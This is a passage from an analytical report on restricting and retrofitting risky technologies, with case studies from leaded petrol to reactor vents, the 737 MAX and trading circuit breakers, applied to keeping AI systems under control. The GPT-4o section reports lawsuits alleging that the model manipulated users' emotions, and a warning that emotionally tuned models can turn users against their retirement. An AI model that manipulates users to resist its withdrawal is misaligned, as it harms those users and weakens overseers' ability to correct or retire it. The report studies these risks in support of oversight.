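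The chapter contains no data and little discussion of how an industry's opponents might gain strength as its harms become more visible. The race Callander describes plausibly explains why advocates of control lose at first, but in the cases Parson reviewed, they often won later.

### Controllers who are unwilling to act

Someone with full authority to restrict a system may still choose not to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. The method treats an organisation as a controller that sends commands to a process and receives information back. In this model, an accident can happen even when no part is broken, because the controller never gave a necessary command, gave it too late or withdrew it too soon, and the analyst looks for the reasons why.

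Controllers may know they should limit an AI system or take it offline, but be unwilling because they depend on it. A pharmacy chain that restricts its system might lose revenue, or its shops might run out of stock. Investors who paid for the system might resist any limit on their returns, and the director who championed it might find it hard to admit that it has a serious fault. These obstacles need different remedies. A tested fallback would keep the shops supplied, for example, but wouldn't protect the director's reputation.

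Barrett and colleagues also warn that organisations may drop a safeguard after a few years without an accident, mistaking luck for proof that they never needed it. Resistance can therefore continue after a rule has passed, as it did in 2022, when Congress waived a deadline for new cockpit alerts on Boeing aircraft. Barrett and colleagues wrote their list as prompts for hazard analysts and tried it on a hypothetical case, so it does not show how often unwillingness is the real obstacle.

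### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues think people keep economies and governments working in their interest partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Less obviously, institutions also need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, where citizens tend to have less influence.

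On this view, reliance on AI weakens the means of correcting it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, which then spend some of their profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Attempts to fix one problem can also worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

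Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and they think the result could be permanent. The argument applies only weakly to a single narrow system, because a chain that replaces a few dozen planners hardly reduces the power of voters. Thousands of such systems together might reduce it, and Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to find out, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Without such measurements, it is difficult to say how far the process has gone.

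In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters have struck over AI. Jedlička expects open conflict between people who have lost work or autonomy and an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies, employees and suppliers whose income depends on the technology. He also expects outcomes to differ between the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

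This criticism is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly as something that a government with AI surveillance could prevent. But resistance often fails. The machine-breakers did not keep the machines out, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. American screenwriters did win contractual limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, but they could do so because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

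Jedlička adds that some people may defend AI systems out of emotional attachment, while others resist them because they feel controlled.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, when about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, the company introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Only developers could still use the old model, through OpenAI's programming interface. Ordinary users protested so strongly that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to bring it back for subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

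*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal. About 13% described reliance on it for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Many users also objected to losing the choice. Sam Altman wrote that this attachment felt "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

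*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes users' attachment a safety concern. Naito (2025) goes further in *The GPT-4o Shock*, arguing that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system. His evidence was 150 posts from the first 48 hours, in which 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. Those figures show that some users were upset, but not whether OpenAI had lost the ability to act.

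On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners disputed the figure, saying that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Even 0.1% would be 700,000 people if it applied to all 700 million weekly users.

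OpenAI went ahead with the second withdrawal on 13 February. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around this withdrawal. The August protest had forced a reversal within days, but the February protest drew more posts and did not, so the volume of protest can't explain the difference. OpenAI probably held firm because it had given notice, had spent six months improving the replacement, and knew that few customers would leave.

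The campaign continued but asked for less. Supporters first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to publish it so that others could run it, and eventually only not to delete it. By October 2026 their main petition had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported no response from OpenAI. The withdrawal was incomplete. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions, and developers kept their access. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a Digital Matters blog post, gives January 2027 as the end of that access.

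A smaller change in September 2025 is probably better evidence about safeguards. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users protested against this too, but the company kept doing it. So users' attachment to GPT-4o did not prevent a safety restriction while the model was still in use.

The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence about what a regulator could achieve, because OpenAI owned the model, wanted to retire it and had a replacement to sell. A regulator who ordered a company to withdraw a profitable model would face opposition from the company as well as its users. GPT-4o's users were a weak interest group by Callander's criteria, with little money and few votes in any one place, but they still delayed the withdrawal by 190 days. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated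 users' emotions. If the allegations are correct, a delay of that length could do serious harm.

### Leaded petrol

A far more powerful industry backed leaded petrol. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died in 1924, and the next year public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public. A government committee found that the evidence it had did not justify a ban, and most American petrol contained lead for the next half-century.

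The Environmental Protection Agency set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. The final American ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, about 70 years after the first public warnings.

Carmakers' interests changed before the limits on lead in petrol took effect. In 1970 Congress ordered large cuts in the pollutants that cause smog, and carmakers decided to meet the requirement with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors had helped found Ethyl, which made the lead additive, but had sold its share in 1962. By 1975 General Motors needed petrol stations across the country to sell unleaded fuel. Because of a law aimed at smog, the additive's makers had lost the car industry, a much larger ally. Ethyl sued the Environmental Protection Agency over the lead limits and lost in 1976.

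Refiners could also stop engines from knocking without lead, by processing the petrol further at a modest extra cost. Many older engines relied on lead to protect their valves, so the agency let refiners go on selling leaded petrol for them while it reduced the amount of lead. The limit fell from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 between 1985 and 1986. Refiners that moved quickly could sell their unused allowance to slower ones, which gave small refineries less reason to fight the rule. The average American's blood lead level had already fallen by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as the lead in petrol declined, and this made the harm much harder to dispute.

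Other countries took longer. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most aerosols containing CFCs in 1978, when manufacturers could already use other propellants or simple pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and their producers opposed further limits. American companies particularly feared rules that would not bind their foreign competitors.

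In 1986 the American CFC industry's lobbying group and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments made the treaty much stricter, and rich countries ended nearly all production by the start of 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the transition.

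DuPont had several reasons to change its position on restricting CFCs. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. An international treaty would restrict the company's competitors as well. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it had the expertise to develop substitutes, which would be worth more once CFCs were scarce. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. But the main substitute for refrigerators went into commercial production only around 1990, after the treaty, so DuPont was not simply waiting with a finished product. The treaty's deadlines gave companies a reason to finish developing substitutes.

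| | Leaded petrol in the United States | CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Early public warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| First major restriction | 1973 | 1978 for American aerosols, 1987 by treaty |
| End of nearly all sales or production | 1996, for road vehicles | 1996 |
| Substitute when restrictions began | Available at modest cost | Available for aerosols, unfinished for refrigerators |
| Producers whose interests changed | Carmakers | DuPont and other chemical companies |
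| Treatment of existing equipment | Low-lead petrol stayed on sale for old cars | Owners kept their refrigerators |

Neither restriction took away anything consumers cared about, since people could still drive and keep food cold. Replacing one AI model with another that does the same job may be similar, but forbidding automated ordering altogether would be much harder, because customers would notice the difference. It is also discouraging that each product took about two decades to disappear even after restrictions began.

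Both cases are successes chosen with hindsight, and political resistance sometimes does block or delay a restriction. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but manufacturers sued, and a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024.

### Wide use without wide support

People who use a technology do not necessarily want to protect it from regulation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. In the same survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's August 2023 survey found much the same balance, with 52% more concerned and 10% more excited.

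Given these figures, voters are unlikely to punish a politician just for restricting AI. Many people use it because an employer or a website gives them no alternative, and they may welcome limits on it. But Olson's argument still applies, since an opinion influences policy mainly when people will vote or campaign on it. The surveys also asked about AI in general, whereas a restriction affects a particular product. Someone who worries about AI may still be angry when a restriction removes a favourite model or makes the pharmacy take an extra week to fill a prescription.

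## Safety equipment ordered after the fact: trains, reactors and aircraft

A restriction that survives political opposition can still be hard to carry out when engineers have to fit new equipment to machines that people use every day. American railways took twelve years to install an automatic braking system that Congress had told them to install in seven. The US nuclear regulator ordered stronger vents on 31 reactors, but not the filters its staff had recommended. Congress waived a new rule on cockpit alerts the same week Boeing missed the deadline. Conditions for a late retrofit were fairly favourable in these industries, which have inspectors, good records and few operators. Parson counts nuclear power and aviation among the better-controlled risks.

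### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, had been recommending automatic protection against such mistakes since 1970. Railways had tested suitable systems, but no law required them to install one. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks.

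The Act required positive train control (PTC) by 31 December 2015. According to the Department of Transportation, the requirement covered main lines with regular passenger trains, and those carrying at least 5 million gross tons a year if the traffic included chemicals that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. Congress did not exempt existing track and locomotives on these lines, but it left more than half of the national network outside the requirement.

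A PTC computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track and its speed limits. It works out where the train is, usually by satellite, and learns by radio what the signals ahead show and how far the train may go. It also keeps calculating how much distance the train needs to stop. A train that travels at speed v and slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a.

A passenger train at 80 miles an hour needs about 1,300 metres to stop if it slows by half a metre per second every second. A heavy freight train at 50 miles an hour might slow by only 0.15 metres per second every second and need almost 1,700. If the driver doesn't brake in time, the computer does. The real calculation also has to allow for slopes and the weight of the train. An overestimate of the stopping distance makes the computer stop trains that were in no danger, while an underestimate makes it brake too late.

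GAO found in 2013 that almost all the railways had chosen overlay systems, which work on top of the existing signals. This made PTC mostly compatible with what was already there, so trains could keep running under the old signals while crews installed and tested the new equipment. A fuller version would have let railways run more trains and use less fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), no American railway was installing it, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadlines. The deadline helped to get PTC installed but discouraged the version that would have recovered more of its cost.

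#### Why the railways missed the deadline

PTC needs radio frequencies along the whole route, and Congress had not set any aside. The large freight railways bought licences and shared them, but commuter railways had to find frequencies in cities where other companies already held most of them. The railways also needed thousands of new antenna poles. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, stopped them from putting up more until it had settled how to protect Native American historic sites, which took about a year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried to speed up the project partly by working with the FCC and the federal council on historic preservation, according to METRO Magazine.

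The other main difficulty was interoperability. American railways routinely run trains on each other's tracks, so a locomotive has to work with the PTC system of every railway it uses. A company could finish its own installation and still have to wait for other railways. The Congressional Research Service still listed both radio spectrum and interoperability as open issues in February 2018, but only interoperability in its September update.

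Congress had several chances to extend the deadline before it became an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015) describes bills from 2012 and 2013 that would have done so, but none became law with the extension included. By September 2015, most railways expected to be late, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Several then announced that they would stop carrying passengers and poisonous chemicals on the affected lines, because running without PTC after 31 December would be illegal.

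In a published study, the chemical industry's trade group, whose members depended on those trains, predicted that a stoppage would bring immediate harm to public health, plant closures and job losses. It called the damage from a long stoppage "irreparable" (quoted in ASIS's *A Deadline Derailment*, 2016). The group wanted an extension, so its forecast deserves some caution, but the threat was hard to ignore because chlorine is used to treat drinking water. Congress extended the deadline about two months before it arrived.

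The new law gave railways until the end of 2018, or 2020 if they met certain conditions. To get the later deadline, Amtrak and the largest freight railways had to be running PTC, or have begun approved trials of it with real trains, on most of the required territory or mileage, according to the Department of Transportation. Smaller railways generally had to have begun trials on at least one section. These conditions were probably more useful than another fixed date alone, because if a railway fell behind, the FRA could act against it without stopping its trains.

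The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* counts 41 railways, 28 of them commuter lines. The delay had victims. In December 2017, two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80 and derailed, killing three people. The railway had not yet switched on PTC there.

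#### A retrofit that failed its cost-benefit test

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated in 2010 that positive train control (PTC) would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and prevent accidents costing $440 million to $674 million. On those figures, PTC would cost about 20 times as much as it would save. The freight railways later put their own spending at more than $11 billion. Passenger railways received over $650 million in federal money, and New York's transport authority borrowed nearly $1 billion more, according to METRO Magazine.

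Positive train control (PTC) doesn't prevent most American railway deaths, which involve people on the track or cars at crossings, so the estimate of its benefits was bound to be small. The estimate may also have given too little weight to a rare disaster, such as a large chlorine leak in a city, but the same money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere. PTC is good evidence that a legislature can force a very expensive retrofit on an industry that the economy depends on, but weaker evidence that doing so was wise.

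### The backfit rule for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has less freedom than Congress. Its rules define a backfit as a change to a plant, or to how a company runs it, that results from a new or changed NRC position. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section, the NRC may normally require a backfit only if an analysis shows that it would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that this increase justifies the cost. The analysis covers the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and whether the change would create new dangers by making the plant more complicated.

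There are three exceptions:

- The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its owner's written commitments.
- The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

The NRC does not consider cost when deciding whether one of these exceptions applies, although cost can influence the choice between two adequate methods. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it. The present wording dates from 1988, after the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the previous version (NRC, 1998).

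The backfit rule is a limited form of grandfathering. The regulator can require changes to an old plant but has to justify each one. This protects companies that invested billions under the old requirements. It also reflects cost, since changing a drawing is much cheaper than cutting a hole in a radioactive building. The disadvantage is that a safeguard can be worth having in every new plant and still not be justified for any existing one.

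### Reactor vents after Fukushima

Thirty-one American reactors had Mark I or Mark II containments, the types used at Fukushima. A containment is the sealed structure around a reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material. In these designs it is fairly small. Steam passes from an upper chamber, the drywell, into a pool of water in the wetwell, where it condenses. If the plant loses power and cooling, pressure builds until operators release gas through a vent or the containment fails.

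The NRC had known for decades that the vents were weak. At some Mark I plants, part of the vent path was sheet-metal ductwork built to withstand only a few pounds per square inch. According to the NRC's *Containment Performance*, high pressure would burst the duct and release gas inside the reactor building, where it could damage equipment that workers needed. NRC staff recommended stronger, "hardened" wetwell vents in 1989, and owners of Mark I plants began installing them, mostly voluntarily.

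In March 2011, operators at Fukushima struggled to open the reactors' vents without electrical power. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. A year later, the NRC ordered reliable hardened vents on 31 American reactors. According to an NRC list of the legal grounds for its orders, the agency classified this one as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the vents were worth their cost.

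That order left out what would happen if operators had to vent after the fuel had melted, when the gas would be highly radioactive. In November 2012, NRC staff recommended vents that could survive those conditions and had filters to trap most of the radioactive material. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* gives the following estimates in 2012 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year:

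| Option | Reactors | Cost | Benefit, best estimate | Benefit, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vents without filters, Mark I | 23 | $72–95 million | $18–22 million | $66–83 million |
| Stronger vents without filters, Mark II | 8 | $52–110 million | $6.2–7.5 million | $24–29 million |
| Stronger vents with filters | 31 | $520–670 million | $42–87 million | $160–230 million |
| Each plant chooses its own way to limit releases | 31 | $180–260 million | $45–71 million | $140–200 million |

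The staff called the last option highly speculative because nobody had worked out what the plants would do. The filter figures assume a cost of $15 million to $20 million per reactor. Power Magazine reported that others thought the equipment would cost $30 million or more, which would make the comparison worse.

The benefits are small because the staff expected such accidents to be very rare. They put the chance of core damage at 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Over roughly 26 more years of operation, the expected number of accidents at all 31 reactors was

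31 × 26 × 0.00002 = 0.016,

or about a 1 in 62 chance of one accident. To be worth $520 million, the filters would have to prevent about $32 billion of damage in that accident, even before discounting.

The staff's model put the damage well below that in most cases. A later NRC summary puts the cost within 50 miles at $1.9 billion for an accident with neither venting nor cooling water. The cost was far higher, about $33 billion, if gas was released from the drywell without a filter, because the gas would not pass through the wetwell's pool. By comparison, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. The gap is large enough to make the staff's result doubtful, even though Fukushima involved three reactors and filters would have prevented only part of the damage. The staff calculated that filters would roughly pay for themselves if accidents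 were 15 times as likely, and noted that a tenfold increase in the damage could have a similar effect.

The NRC's staff therefore recommended filters for benefits they could not put a dollar value on. Filters would provide another barrier if others failed, and might make officials less hesitant to order venting in an emergency. In March 2013, the NRC's five commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters immediately, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*. They ordered the stronger vents without filters and asked the staff to study filtering as part of a new regulation.

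The cost-benefit figures cannot fully explain this choice. Filters would have cost 6 to 16 times their best-estimate benefit. The unfiltered vents for Mark II reactors would have cost 7 to 18 times theirs, yet the NRC approved the vents as a cost-justified safety improvement. The total bill, which was several times higher for filters, may have influenced the commissioners. The backfit rule left them considerable room for judgement.

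#### Why the staff changed their minds

The staff withdrew their recommendation in June 2015. The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) gives three main reasons. A more detailed analysis found that core damage after a long power failure was less likely than the staff had thought. Plants were also preparing to pump in water from outside after a meltdown, which would cool the molten fuel and help keep the containment intact. And a filter does nothing about radioactive gas that escapes by another route. The calculated risk of a fatal cancer for people living nearby was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal.

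These are good reasons, and they show that one retrofit can weaken the case for the next. But the safety goal is based on individual deaths from radiation. The staff accepted that filters would reduce the area of contaminated land and the number of people who would have to leave their homes. At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody in the short term, but more than 150,000 people left the area. A test based on deaths therefore gave little weight to the kind of harm that had prompted the discussion.

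In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against asking for public comment on filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who wanted the filters. The NRC staff acknowledged that most other countries with such reactors were requiring filters at the majority of their plants.

Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) points out that Japan's regulator made filtered vents a condition of restarting reactors of this type. Those reactors were already shut, so their owners lost money every day until they complied, while American reactors kept earning money as the NRC studied the question. The shutdown gave Japanese owners a financial incentive to comply quickly rather than delay, but Japan had to import fuel at great cost to replace the lost electricity.

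Installing the American vents did not require long shutdowns, because reactors stop every 18 to 24 months for refuelling and the NRC scheduled much of the post-Fukushima work around those stops. The NRC's *Update on Tier 1 Activities* reports that nine sites received extra time to complete a related emergency-cooling plan because the plan relied on the new vents. The last stage of the vent order was due by the middle of 2019, eight years after the accident.

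### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing has produced new versions of it since. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must meet the latest safety standards, except that it may keep older standards for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX under these rules in 2017, as an amendment to the original approval.

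This gave Boeing a strong reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s. Airlines also wanted their pilots to move to it without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down, so the aircraft would handle more like its predecessor.

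MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that regulators had focused too much on individual changes rather than on how they affected the whole aircraft.

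Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. The FAA did so on 13 March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the sensors detected a problem, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Airlines could cope because only 387 MAX aircraft were in service. US carriers had 72 of them, including 34 at Southwest, which also had about 700 older 737s. The carriers cancelled flights and lost money, but most passengers could still travel. Grounding every 737 would have been a much harder decision because it would have disrupted far more travel.

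#### The rule on cockpit alerts

The crashes also drew attention to the 737's old system of warning lights. In both accidents, one bad sensor set off several alerts at once, including a false stall warning that shook the pilot's control column. Most modern airliners have a central screen that lists problems by urgency. The FAA had strengthened its standard for cockpit alerts in 2010 but exempted the MAX from parts of it after Boeing argued that compliance would be impractical. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had put the cost at more than $10 billion, much of it for training pilots.

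In December 2020, Congress banned the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a modern alerting system after 27 December 2022. The ban did not affect MAX models already certified. Boeing expected the two remaining models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, to be approved before the deadline, but they were not. Its chief executive said in 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help.

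Boeing argued that a different alerting system on two models would confuse pilots who flew several versions of the 737. Relatives of the crash victims replied that Boeing had used similarity between models to avoid safety improvements before. Both arguments have some force. Pilots benefit from consistent cockpits, but if consistency always justifies keeping the old system, no version of the 737 will get a new one.

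Congress waived the deadline in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022. In exchange, it required two retrofits across the MAX fleet. One gives the aircraft another source of data on its angle to the oncoming air, so that it can detect a faulty sensor. The other lets pilots silence false stall and speed warnings. New aircraft must have both within a year of the MAX 10's certification, and existing aircraft within three years.

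This exchange may well protect more passengers than the original rule. A new alerting system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would not have made the roughly 1,000 MAX aircraft delivered by the end of 2022 any safer, while the retrofits directly address the kind of sensor failure that began both accidents. But Congress could have required the retrofits without granting the waiver. It also set their deadline at three years after the MAX 10's repeatedly delayed certification. At the end of 2025, three years after the waiver, the FAA had not certified the MAX 10, so the period for existing aircraft had not begun.

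### Legal power, continued operation and accidents

| Retrofit | Who decided | Did operation continue? | Accident before the decision | Treatment of existing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Congress | Yes, under the old signals | Chatsworth, 2008 | Covered on the listed lines |
| Stronger reactor vents | NRC | Yes, with work during refuelling | Fukushima, 2011 | Covered after the NRC justified the change |
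| Reactor filters | NRC, which declined | Yes | Fukushima, 2011 | Left as it was |
| MCAS repair | FAA and foreign regulators | No, for about 20 months | Two crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Grounded until repaired |
| Modern cockpit alerts | Congress, which waived its rule | Yes | The same two crashes | Exempt, but due for other retrofits |

Whether a safeguard was required depended more on legal power than on its measured value. By official estimates, positive train control (PTC) cost about 20 times its benefit, while reactor filters cost 6 to 16 times theirs. Congress could require PTC anyway, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to satisfy a test it had written for itself before requiring filters. A regulator with a similar test for AI might be able to restrict new systems easily but have to prove its case each time for those already in use.

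The largest retrofits were feasible because railways and reactor owners could do the work around normal service. They mainly had to pay for equipment and labour, and largely avoided the daily losses that the pharmacy chain would face in a shutdown. This took longer, so passengers and people living near reactors faced the old risk for years. The MCAS repair was also slow, even though much of it was software, because Boeing kept finding further problems and regulators had to test the result.

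Deadlines were weakest when the penalty for missing them would have hurt the public or a major employer. Congress could not credibly threaten to stop the trains in 2016, and it did not want to be blamed for the end of the MAX 10. The railways eventually finished because Congress replaced the threat of a general stoppage with conditions that the FRA could check one railway at a time, while Boeing's deadline had no such intermediate steps.

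Every one of these decisions followed an accident, although experts had already identified the danger on the railways and in the reactors. The accident could happen in another country, as when American regulators acted within a year of Fukushima. An accident did not guarantee a particular safeguard, as the filters and cockpit alerts show. Because these cases all began with well-known accidents, we can't use them to judge how often regulators quietly order retrofits before anyone is hurt. The NRC's 1989 work on vents is a partial example of such early action, since it came 22 years before Fukushima, when no American reactor had yet had to vent after a meltdown of this kind.

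## Finance: adding controls to automated trading and shared AI suppliers

Stock exchanges added one safeguard much faster than the railways or reactor owners added theirs. In June 2010, about five weeks after a sudden crash, they began pausing trade in individual stocks whose prices moved too far. Regulators also proposed a shared record of orders that spring, but it took until 2024. Computers already did most of the trading by 2010, so both safeguards were added to a market that could not easily go back to human traders.

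### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the company could have sold the contracts in one block or had a trader manage the sale. Instead, it used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

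The algorithm therefore sold faster when volume rose. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next was 900, and if they exchanged 40,000, its target was 3,600. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold and soon resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them.

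*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the official timeline. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began while the original seller was still selling.

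The five-second pause did not apply to shares. Many firms had switched off their trading systems when prices began moving strangely, and orders to sell at any price found almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

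Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to take the last contracts available at each price. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, on the day of the crash and other days. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

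### Pauses and price bands

Some people wanted to tax or ban high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues preferred short pauses because a pause gives buyers time to return, while the traders would pass the cost of a tax on to everyone else. The recovery after the five-second pause in Chicago supports this view, although a single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The exchanges' first version, in June 2010, stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In April 2013 they began replacing it with price bands, which forbid trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% for most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange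 stops trading the stock for at least five minutes.

The bands themselves caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. The exchanges responded by changing how trading resumes in a paused stock, which was much easier than building the system had been.

### Risk checks and Knight Capital's loss

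Brokers can also stop a bad order before it reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It had proposed the rule in January, before the flash crash. A broker's systems must reject orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. They must also block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. In simple form, that second check lets an order through only if

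value of current positions + value of unfilled orders + value of the new order ≤ limit.

The SEC required brokers to comply with most of the rule by 14 July 2011 and with the remainder by 30 November. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, was therefore already subject to it when the firm's software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

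1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It left the old code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for another purpose. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
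4. On 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.
5. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

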